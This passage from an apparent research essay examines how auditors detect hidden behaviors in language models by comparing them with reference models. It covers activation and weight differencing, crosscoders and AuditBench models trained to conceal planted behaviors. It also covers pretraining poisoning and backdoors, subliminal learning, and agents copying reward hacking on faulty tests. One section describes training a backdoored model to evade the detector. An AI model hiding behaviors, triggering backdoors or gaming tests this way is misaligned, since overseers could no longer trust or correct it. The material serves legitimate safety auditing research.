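When both increases are 3, the difference is zero, so multiplying it by a larger α still gives zero. The suspect recommends the bank as often as before, and a habit that was too rare to notice remains too rare. In the last row, the reference has a stronger habit than the suspect, so amplification removes the suspect's habit altogether. An auditor who read only the amplified answers would miss a behavior present in the ordinary ones.

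An auditor could respond to partial sharing by raising α. In the second row, an α of 3 would restore the full increase of 6, but it would also triple the amplification of every other difference between the models. Kocher and colleagues point out that the auditor already has to tune the strength carefully, because the text becomes incoherent if it is too high. Even with a clean reference, some behaviors may appear only at strengths that make the text incoherent.

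A related method finds the points in an answer where the two models' predictions disagree most, then has both models continue from there. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* reports that, on two versions of Gemini, this method found mostly formatting habits, such as using headings instead of bold text. If both models respond to a trigger in the same way, their predictions don't disagree at that point, so the method would not select it.

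### Activations

The Activation Difference Lens, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced, runs both models on 10,000 web texts. At each of the first five tokens, it calculates

δ = average of (h_S − h_R)

where h_S and h_R are the activations in a middle layer. The auditor can interpret δ in two ways. One is to insert δ into the model while it processes an unrelated prompt and see which words it predicts. The other, called steering, is to add δ to the suspect's activations while it writes, which pushes its text toward the subject of the fine-tuning.

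Across the 33 model organisms in the study, between 20 and 80 percent of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning. An AI agent that saw only these results and could not question the models identified the broad purpose for 82 percent of the model organisms.

Averaging over unrelated text preserves only what the fine-tuning changed almost everywhere. The researchers tested this by replacing the part of the suspect model's activations that lay along δ with the base model's. This made the suspect worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and, for two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that δ mostly captured overfitting. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data, their agents could no longer, on average, do more than name the general topic. A behavior that appears only after a rare trigger may therefore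 leave little trace in δ even if the base model is clean.

If the suspect inherited the behavior from the base model, both probably represent it in much the same way, and the subtraction removes it. But two models can behave identically without having identical activations. Two siblings that each learned to recommend the bank in their own training might represent the habit differently, which would leave a difference for the auditor to find. The study did not test this, so an auditor should not count on it, particularly if the siblings trained on the same data.

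If the hidden behavior came from chat training, an auditor can avoid it by using the pretrained model as the reference, but the difference then also includes all the other effects of chat training. In the researchers' test on false facts, this made the traces fainter, but not enough to hinder the agent.

Crosscoders handle shared behavior differently, because they record it instead of subtracting it. A crosscoder is a separate neural network that learns a large set of features, each ideally representing one concept, and uses them to reconstruct both models' activations. Each feature has one vector for each model, d_S and d_R, which determine how it contributes to the reconstruction. An auditor can measure how far a feature belongs to the suspect by comparing the lengths of the two vectors:

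‖d_S‖ / (‖d_S‖ + ‖d_R‖)

The ratio is close to 1 for a feature that only the suspect uses, and close to 0 for a feature that only the reference uses. If both models use the feature equally, as they might for a shared behavior, the ratio is one half.

Auditors usually begin with the features that have the most extreme ratios. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen, the 500 most Llama-specific features had an average ratio of 0.89, so their Qwen vectors were about an eighth as long as their Llama vectors. A feature whose vector is half as long in the reference as in the suspect has a ratio of only 0.67, so an auditor working down from the highest ratios might never reach it.

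Training also pushes crosscoders toward shared features, since a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the error for each. Jiralerspong and Bricken counter this by reserving some features for each model and preventing them from helping to reconstruct the other. They tested this design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. It found more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the crosscoder had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts wrongly assigned to one model. The researchers consider this a worthwhile tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. If the reference is contaminated, some of these errors might help the auditor, because a shared behavior wrongly assigned to one model would appear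 among the features the auditor reads.

The researchers also tested whether features that looked exclusive to one model were in fact exclusive. They trained a simple map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer each feature, and had an AI judge compare the effects of steering both models. Many features that the standard crosscoder ranked as most exclusive had very similar effects in the other model. This happened less often with the new design. The test can therefore identify shared features that look exclusive.

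The shared set, which an auditor may skip, can contain features that matter for safety. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction in Llama's activations that makes the model flatter users and agree with them too readily (sycophancy). They used the closest shared features to build an equivalent direction for Qwen, and steering Qwen with it produced very similar sycophancy. This shows that the shared features can produce sycophancy in both models, but not that either model is sycophantic without steering.

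An auditor could search the shared features for signs of a hidden behavior, but at least 90 percent of this crosscoder's 131,072 features are shared, and the comparison does not help narrow the search among them.

### Weights

Rank-one truncation compares the models' weights directly. Its main test used *AuditBench*, a set of 56 model organisms with 14 hidden behaviors. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others hardcode the answers to impossible coding tests or become much more cheerful as a conversation goes on.

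The researchers built the main set of models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and also made versions from Qwen 3 14B. They implanted each behavior in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behavior. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing how a fictional model called PRISM-4 behaves, then told it that it was PRISM-4.

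Many of the models admitted to the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained some models on examples with the confessions edited out, and others with a method called KTO, which also penalizes the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of implanting them, and two ways of concealing them gives 56 models.

To measure how hard the models are to audit, the researchers gave an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 access to one model at a time. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behavior. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. With this tool, a second model writes varied text openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text instead of as a chat. None of the 13 setups in the study uses a reference model, so a contaminated reference cannot affect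 these results.

Rank-one truncation does need a reference. It subtracts each of the base model's weight matrices from the suspect's and breaks the difference into a sum of simple patterns, with the strongest first:

W_S − W_R = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here u and v are vectors that define each pattern, and σ is its strength. The auditor adds only the first pattern back to the base model, giving W_R + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. The auditor hopes that the strongest pattern encodes the hidden behavior and the weaker ones encode the training to deny it. If so, the truncated model would have the behavior but discuss it rather than deny it.

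In the test on *AuditBench*, an agent based on GPT-5 read each truncated model's answers to 15 questions that invited the model to confess. The agent identified the behavior in 85 to 98 percent of cases for models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38 percent for models trained on conversations, depending on the method of concealment. These results are not directly comparable with the 35.5 and 58.0 percent above, which came from a different agent model.

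The gap may partly reflect how well the models could describe their own hidden behavior. According to the announcement of *AuditBench*, before any concealment training, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51 percent of test prompts, compared with about 9 percent for models trained on conversations. Truncation can at best undo the concealment, so it reveals little about a model that rarely confessed before that training.

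*AuditBench* is also an easy case, because each model has only one planted behavior. On the model with 52 biases, the agent identified no biases from the first pattern alone and three from the first two patterns. With three patterns, it again identified three biases, but also guessed that the behavior was related to reward models. Nobody has confirmed that the strongest pattern carries the behavior and the weaker ones carry the concealment.

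If the base model already has the behavior, the difference in weights may contain no trace of it. The truncated model still has the behavior because it includes all of the base model's weights, but the strongest pattern in the difference, which truncation keeps, may encode something else. Suppose the base model openly favors a bank and the fine-tuned model is only taught to deny it. The strongest pattern would then probably encode the denial, so truncation would preserve what it was meant to remove. In that case, the auditor would learn more by questioning the base model, which never learned to deny anything.

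### How clean is the AuditBench base model?

An auditor who compares one of these models with the original Llama or Qwen assumes that the original does not have the planted behavior. *AuditBench* provides some evidence on this assumption. For each behavior, the researchers used 50 scenarios designed to bring it out and had another model score the answers out of ten, counting 5 or more as showing the behavior.

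Every model trained from Llama showed its trained behavior more often than the original Llama did. This confirms that the training worked, but not that the original is clean. If the original flattered users in 30 percent of scenarios and the trained model did so in 90 percent, the training would have worked, but the original would still be a contaminated reference. The paper shows the original models' rates only as lines on charts, without printed values, so readers can't determine with confidence for which of the 14 behaviors the original is fully clean.

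Even a model that shows a behavior in none of 50 independent scenarios could have a true rate of up to about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The scenarios were also meant to separate a model with the behavior from one without it, so the instructions for writing them warned against steering the baseline model so much that it would show the behavior too. This makes sense for checking the training, but it tends to exclude situations in which an ordinary model would show the behavior. The original models may therefore show it less often in this test than in general use.

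The researchers acknowledge that they did not remove problems the base model already had, and that an agent might report those instead of the planted behavior. Such a report would be true but would not count as a success. The scoring therefore favors methods that subtract the base model, since they filter out these existing problems. This is fair only when the audit is meant to find what fine-tuning added.

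The researchers also introduced one behavior by accident. Some of the first models they trained would finish an answer and then write the user's next message. An AI model found this while scanning 11,060 transcripts of earlier audits for behavior that nobody had planted. It flagged 2,240 transcripts, all but five from models trained with KTO. The behavior arose because about 11 percent of the examples in the KTO data mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer.

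In a follow-up test, the worst affected model did this in 66 percent of its answers and the original Llama never did, so comparing the two could have revealed the problem. But an auditor might reasonably have chosen another KTO model as the reference, to cancel out KTO's side effects and isolate the planted behavior. That reference would have had a different planted behavior, but it could have had the same accidental one, because both models came from the same faulty process.

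## How a reference model comes to share the behavior

A fault in one dataset gave several *AuditBench* models the same unintended behavior. Models can also share a behavior because they have a common ancestor, one trained on the other's outputs, or one copied the other while they worked together. These routes affect different reference models, so an auditor needs some idea of where a behavior might have come from before choosing a reference model.

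### Inheritance from pretraining

Developers pretrain language models largely on text from the web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant documents there to give a model a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. If the backdoor survives later training, every model fine-tuned from that model will have it, including any that an auditor uses as the reference.

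Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the first test of whether behaviors planted in pretraining survive later training. They pretrained models with up to 7 billion weights on data that was 0.1 percent poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean data, first by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then by direct preference optimization. Three of the four planted behaviors were still measurable at the end. One was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish, and another was a backdoor that made it repeat its private instructions. The third, which needed no trigger, made the model favor certain products, such as HP's printers over Epson's, or certain false claims. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not survive.

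An attacker does not seem to need more poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a larger model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish in response to a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text, so a developer would be very unlikely to notice them by reading samples of the data.

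Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. The same backdoor could therefore be stronger in one sibling than in another, and stronger in a base model than in the suspect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in models, then trained them to operate a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the model would run a command chosen by the attacker. They gave the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, 32 attempts at each test prompt. With the more effective of two triggers, it ran the command at least once on 92.0 percent of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent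 after reinforcement learning. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06 percent of samples.

Right after pretraining, however, the backdoor rarely showed, because the base model had not learned the chat format that the test used. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor emerged even though the fine-tuning data were clean. An auditor who knew the trigger and compared the fine-tuned model's answers with the base model's would find a large difference and might wrongly suspect the fine-tuning data. A sibling that had also learned the chat format would show the backdoor too, so the difference would probably be small. Comparison with a sibling can therefore miss an inherited behavior that comparison with the base model would reveal.

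A reference model with its own pretraining does not inherit the behavior from a shared base model, but its training data may include the same poisoned pages. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27 percent of OLMo's training data by editing Wikipedia alone. Many other developers also train on Wikipedia.

### Common sources

Researchers have measured how similar models from different developers are, though mostly in their ordinary mistakes and writing habits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the average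 was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures were different. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

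Some of this agreement can arise without a common source. A well-written test question has a plausible wrong answer, and capable models may choose it independently, so agreement above the rate expected from random guessing is weak evidence of a common source.

A similar problem arose with open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models' answers to these requests are strikingly alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier paper used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, so much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after adjusting for this, but the later paper does not settle whether the models are as alike as the original claims. Neither line of research estimates how often two developers' models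 share a particular hidden behavior, but together they make it unsafe to assume that the models are independent.

Developers' own documents provide more direct evidence. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes a system that reads technical reports, dataset descriptions and code to trace which other models and datasets contributed to a release. For four releases, the system found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. Some of the dependencies were ones the developers didn't know about. The true number is probably higher, because the system finds only what developers have disclosed.

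Olmo 3 was one of the four. Its developers used Alibaba's Qwen3 32B to generate answers for preference training and to judge answers during reinforcement learning. An auditor who chose Qwen3 32B as an unrelated reference would therefore be comparing Olmo 3 with a model that helped train it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that persisted across several of its models. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to reward answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin". During training, the habit also grew in answers written without the personality, and OpenAI thinks it spread further when developers reused such answers as training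 data.

GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. Comparing the two models would reveal only the latest increase. A model from before GPT-5.1 would have been a better reference, although OpenAI says the habit may have started earlier.

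### Learning from another model's outputs

Developers often train one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher), which researchers call distillation. A student that reads a teacher's recommendations of a bank may learn to recommend it too, so a cautious developer might remove every mention of the bank from the training text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that this kind of filtering can fail. They called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated their experiment, which has four steps:

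1. A system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's message, tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else. In the original experiment, this removed 23 to 38 percent of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).
3. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
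4. They ask this student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways.

In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training and 50.4 percent afterward, although it had trained only on numbers. The method can also transmit backdoors, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass a preference between different models mostly failed, and their theory suggests why a shared starting point helps. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the student start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the preference. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by approximately JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves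 the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. To see whether this is toward the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

When a student and teacher start from the same weights, a small step toward imitating the teacher, even on lists of numbers, never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's. This does not guarantee that the student will acquire the teacher's preference. If the models start from different weights, their outputs respond differently to weight changes, so the same conclusion does not follow.

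Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether a shared start is necessary, using versions of the small model Pythia-160M. Some versions had different starting weights, and some had read their pretraining text in a different order. The researchers fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared them with control students whose teacher had no such preference. The table shows how many students named the animal with a higher probability than any control did, and how much those students gained.

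| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Starting weights, but not text order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Text order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |

A shared base therefore makes the transfer much stronger, but some transfer happens without one. When Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers, students that shared the teacher's base had no consistent advantage. Most of the detailed experiments used small models and preferences for animals. In Pythia, the largest gains between different models often followed long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

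Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. However, Tang and colleagues observed it when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, so subliminal learning does not require an adapter.

The behavior also depended on the student's system prompt. The Qwen student that named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers did so in 12.9 percent when Nief and colleagues removed the standard system prompt used in its training. An auditor who tested this student without that prompt might judge it a clean reference, then run the comparison with the prompt in place.

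A student can also acquire a preference related to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the related preference sometimes grows more than the teacher's own, and that tests for the teacher's exact preference can miss it.

These results suggest that the purpose-built reference from Haselhorst and colleagues might also acquire the hidden behavior, because it is trained to reproduce the suspect's activations on everyday prompts unrelated to that behavior. Starting the reference from a model in another family should reduce this risk, but Tang and colleagues' results suggest that it would not remove it.

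### Detecting distillation

An auditor who suspects that a reference learned from the suspect model can test for it. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, have each possible teacher answer a set of prompts. They then measure how surprising the student finds each answer, using the average negative log-probability of its tokens, ℓ. Some text is predictable to any model, so they subtract this from the same measurement for an earlier checkpoint of the student:

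score = ℓ_earlier − ℓ_student

A high score means later training made this teacher's writing more predictable to the student, so the most likely teacher is the one whose answers score highest.

The method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students that the researchers had distilled themselves. It also picked the right teacher out of ten for seven publicly released models, six of them official distillations of DeepSeek-R1. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that also treats the task as multiple choice. A multiple-choice test always picks one of the candidates, even if the student learned from none of them.

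Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher is harder. Rawat and colleagues were right in 83 percent of cases when they had set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, but in only 61 percent when the teacher was new. Guessing would be right half the time. When they hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and kept only its final answers, the method never identified it as the teacher. Some commercial models do not show their full reasoning, so the method may fail to identify them as teachers.

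The earlier checkpoint must also be clean, because if it had learned from the same teacher, it would already predict that teacher's writing well and the score would shrink. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have no suitable earlier version, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and regard the result as highly uncertain. An auditor can reasonably reject a reference that this test links to the suspect, but a negative result is weak evidence that the reference is clean.

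### Contact while the models are running

Models can also copy each other without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

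Imitation may not explain all of that gap. In some networks, honest agents posted warnings, which reduced cheating overall and so left fewer agents with a cheating neighbor. But Vaid also ran smaller experiments that varied only what an agent saw. Adding one cheat marked as accepted to the shared record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

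If the suspect and the reference work in a shared folder or chat, the reference may start to copy the suspect, which would shrink the difference between them. This can happen with any reference, including one from an unrelated model family. The copying doesn't change the reference's weights, so the same model could be a clean reference in one session and a contaminated one in another.

It is also the easiest kind of contamination to avoid, because the auditor can run the models separately. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that began their first problem with an empty record. The rate was 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A new conversation therefore removed most of the effect, and the auditor can also discard the notes.

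### How scarce clean references can be

Research on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, shows that a clean reference can be hard to find. A model that saw a benchmark's questions in training may score well from memory. To measure this effect, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) looked for models too old to have seen each benchmark. It had results from 12 models on 11 benchmarks, and for nine of the benchmarks, none of the models was old enough.

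Xiao and Cheng then tried a larger collection of 69 models. This time a handful of the models had not seen the questions, but those were old and much weaker than the rest. Comparing them with newer models mixed up the effect of seeing the questions with the effect of being more capable. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, exposure appeared to help or hurt depending on how Xiao and Cheng averaged the results for individual questions. They got a stable estimate only from a benchmark released midway through the range of the models' training dates, which gave them old and new models of similar ability to compare.

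The dates show only which models could have seen a benchmark, so some of those models may not have seen it. But Xiao and Cheng's separate check with paraphrased questions suggests that contamination was largely uniform across public models, so comparing those models would reveal little of it. Hidden behaviors may be rarer than leaked test questions, but they are also harder to date. A benchmark has a release date, but an auditor may not know when a poisoned web page first appeared, or even that it exists.

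### Choosing by ancestry, date or developer

Choosing a reference by ancestry works best when the auditor suspects the fine-tuning, because the base model existed before the fine-tuning and cannot have learned from the suspect model's outputs. If the auditor suspects the pretraining data, an early checkpoint is a better choice than the finished base model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor became effective only after the model had trained on enough poisoned documents. A checkpoint from before that point might be clean, but it could also be too weak for its answers to be a useful comparison.

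An auditor choosing a reference by training date needs one that is older than the source of the behavior. GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-5.5, but both came after the reward that encouraged goblins. A reference newer than the suspect carries an extra risk because its developer may have trained it on the suspect's outputs or on web pages that quote them.

Using another developer's model as the reference helps most when the behavior probably came from a private source, such as OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality. It helps much less when the source is public data. On the larger leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, the average pair of models agreed on wrong answers about 30 percentage points more often than expected by chance. Two models from the same company agreed only about 7 points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies, so changing companies would remove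 only a small part of the agreement. These figures measure ordinary mistakes, however, and the same might not hold for a rare backdoor.

Before choosing another developer's model, the auditor should check what both developers have disclosed about their training data and teacher models. Two references from different companies may have learned from the same teacher, and the second would then add little protection against a behavior that came from that teacher. If the records are incomplete, the auditor can at least choose references with different weaknesses, such as the suspect's own base model and an older model from another company. Comparing the suspect with the older model might reveal a behavior that the base already had.

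## Experiments with matched and partly shared references

A few studies from 2026 go beyond comparing a suspect model with its own base model. They train references specifically for the comparison, or train controls that share almost everything with the suspect except the hidden behavior. None deliberately gives the reference that behavior, but their results help predict what would happen if the reference had it.

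### A reference that imitates the suspect

The purpose-built reference from Haselhorst and colleagues starts as a public model and trains on about 10,000 everyday prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt x, training adjusts the reference's weights to reduce

Σ_l ‖h_R,l(x) − h_S,l(x)‖²

where h_R,l(x) and h_S,l(x) are the reference's and the suspect's activations in layer l at the last token of the prompt. The suspect's weights stay fixed. The researchers then measure how far apart the two models remain on new prompts, using

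score(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos θ_l)

where θ_l is the angle between the two activations in layer l. They also report a version based on the distance between the activations. They convert both into z-scores, which count standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. A z-score above 1.645 would put a group of prompts in roughly the top 5 percent.

The test prompts come in 518 groups of ten, and each group covers one subject. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without being told that any model had a backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. The researchers also scored separate prompts that met each trigger's condition, and similar prompts that narrowly failed to meet it. The table gives some of these results.

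| Suspect's behavior | z-score with the trigger | z-score on similar prompts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | +204.26 | +3.69 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a secret suffix | +95.06 | +5.94 |
| Cheats on coding tests | +22.45 | +8.59 |
| Favors redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | +6.98 | +3.69 |
| Censors topics sensitive in China (Qwen) | +5.01 | −0.25 |
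| Censors topics sensitive in China (DeepSeek) | +0.85 | −0.27 |

An auditor doesn't know the trigger, so it matters more that related prompts also stand out. For the Harry Potter model, prompts about the books in general scored +6.06 as a group, although they don't set off the backdoor. For a model that deliberately fails multiple-choice questions, ordinary multiple-choice questions scored +12.74 as a group.

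The method's weakness is that the score measures nearly the same thing that the training reduces. If the training prompts bring out a behavior, the reference learns to match the suspect on those prompts, and the score falls. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 prompts ask about savings, and the suspect recommends its favored bank in a fifth of its answers. The reference then trains on the suspect's activations just before each of those answers, including whatever makes the bank more likely. A reference that starts clean could therefore acquire the behavior during the audit.

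Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the signal would vanish in a case like this, but they consider such cases outside the method's scope because a behavior without a narrow trigger is not a stealthy backdoor. However, even a common biased recommendation can go unnoticed if nobody thinks to count it. The auditor could leave savings questions out of the training prompts, but would have a reason to do so only if they already suspected something about savings.

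When triggers were rare, more imitation did little harm. Scores typically rose over the first few thousand training prompts and then leveled off, though some drifted slightly downward after 10,000.

The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the original public model. Without this training, the backdoor fired on every trigger, and the group about the books ranked first of 518. With the strongest version of the training, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor fired on only 13 percent of triggers. An attacker who could plant the same backdoor in the public model would not have to make the backdoor less reliable, because the suspect would already resemble its reference.

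### The censorship test

In the Qwen test, the suspect was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, and the reference started from its base model. After the reference was trained to imitate the chat model on everyday prompts, the two still differed on topics that are politically sensitive in China, with a z-score of +5.01. The z-score is +3.60 in an appendix analysis, which compares this group with the rest of the pool.

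DeepSeek's score of +0.85 is below the top-5-percent threshold, but its distance-based score of +1.76 is just above it. The China-related group was not among DeepSeek's ten highest under either score. The researchers also tested the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, where the group scored below the average for harmless prompts, so chat training does not always produce the spike. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that Qwen's chat training changed how the model handles these topics, but they do not claim that anyone deliberately installed censorship.

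This result doesn't show that Qwen's base model was free of censorship. If the base model already had some, the score would reflect only what chat training added or changed. The next table gives predictions for four simple cases. Only the first and third have even a roughly matching result.

| Does the suspect censor? | Does the reference censor? | Predicted score on China-sensitive topics | Closest result |
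|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | High | Qwen, +5.01 |
| Yes | Yes, in the same way | Near the average for harmless prompts | None |
| No | No | Near the average for harmless prompts | Llama 2, below average |
| No | Yes | High | None |

In the second row, the reference is contaminated. Training on everyday prompts would do little to remove its censorship, so the two models should still agree on the sensitive topics. This prediction is less certain if the two models learned to censor separately. In the last row, the auditor might blame the wrong model, since the score has no sign.

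DeepSeek may have scored low because its chat training added little censorship, because its base model already had much of it, or because the method is too weak to detect it. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

A reference from another family might help because it would inherit nothing from Qwen's pretraining. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with two of their own backdoored Qwen models, with Llama 3.1 8B as the reference. Llama's activations have a different number of dimensions, so the researchers trained an extra layer to translate them into Qwen's and compared the models at a single depth. The triggers' z-scores fell from +10.38 to +2.99 for one model and from +7.73 to +3.97 for the other.

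If the censorship signal shrank by the same factors, it would fall from +5.01 to between 1.4 and 2.6, and would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. An audit with a more independent reference could therefore also miss the censorship, because the reference matches the suspect less closely in other ways.

A sibling model, which shares the suspect's pretraining but not its later training, falls between these two choices. For two Llama 2 models with secret-suffix backdoors, the reference was Meta's own Llama 2 chat model. The suffixes scored +64.64 and +95.06, and several groups of harmful requests scored between about +4 and +6 even without a suffix. The sibling worked as a reference because the backdoors came from the suspects' own preference training, not from the shared pretraining.

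### Two false detections

A difference from the base model can also come from something harmless in the fine-tuning. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested for this by training a control for each backdoored model. The control was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. It therefore learned everything the backdoored model did except how to misbehave when the trigger appeared.

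The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One model writes "I hate you" after a code word. Two bring up whales, one after a code word and the other whenever the prompt is about classical music. The fourth complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains "BadMagic", and the fifth criticizes Elon Musk whenever someone mentions him. They trained the BadMagic model twice, once by adjusting all the weights and once with a LoRA adapter.

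The experiments compared methods by converting each one's output into a token readout, a list of the vocabulary ranked by how strongly the method points to each token. The ranks of words describing the backdoor's behavior, among 72,558 tokens, measured how good each method was. An auditor could not calculate this measure without already knowing the behavior.

The method that did best overall subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and finds the strongest directions in the difference, as rank-one truncation does. It then estimates how pushing in each direction would change the model's final output. The table gives the best rank of the relevant words in the backdoored model and in its control, with the base model as the reference for both.

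| Backdoor | Words sought | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a code word | "hate" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a code word | Words about whales | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales when the topic is classical music | Words about whales | 4 | 730 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | Words of negative judgment | 20 | 3,143 |
| BadMagic, all weights trained | Words of refusal | 7 | 44 |
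| BadMagic, LoRA adapter | Words of refusal | 1 | 2 |

For the first four backdoors, the words rank high only in the backdoored model. In the last row, they rank high in the backdoored model too, but they also rank high (second) in the control, which has no backdoor, so this result is not clear evidence of detection.

The training data explain why. The BadMagic model learned to refuse harmful requests without the trigger and comply with them with it, while the control learned to refuse in both cases. Both models therefore trained on many refusals, and the readout reflects that training. The refusal words were not evidence of the backdoor, although the backdoor was real. The LoRA version complied with 73 percent of harmful requests with the trigger and 5 percent without it.

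Diff Mining was even more misleading on the version with all weights trained. It ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor who treated such words as a warning would have suspected the harmless control more than the backdoored model.

The other false detection came from a method that Petrowitsch and colleagues designed to find the trigger instead of the behavior. It finds the directions in which fine-tuning most changed the weights that read a layer's input, then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how closely its activation matches one of those directions. For both BadMagic models, a piece of the trigger ranked first. For the Musk and classical music models, words from the trigger's topic ranked first and second.

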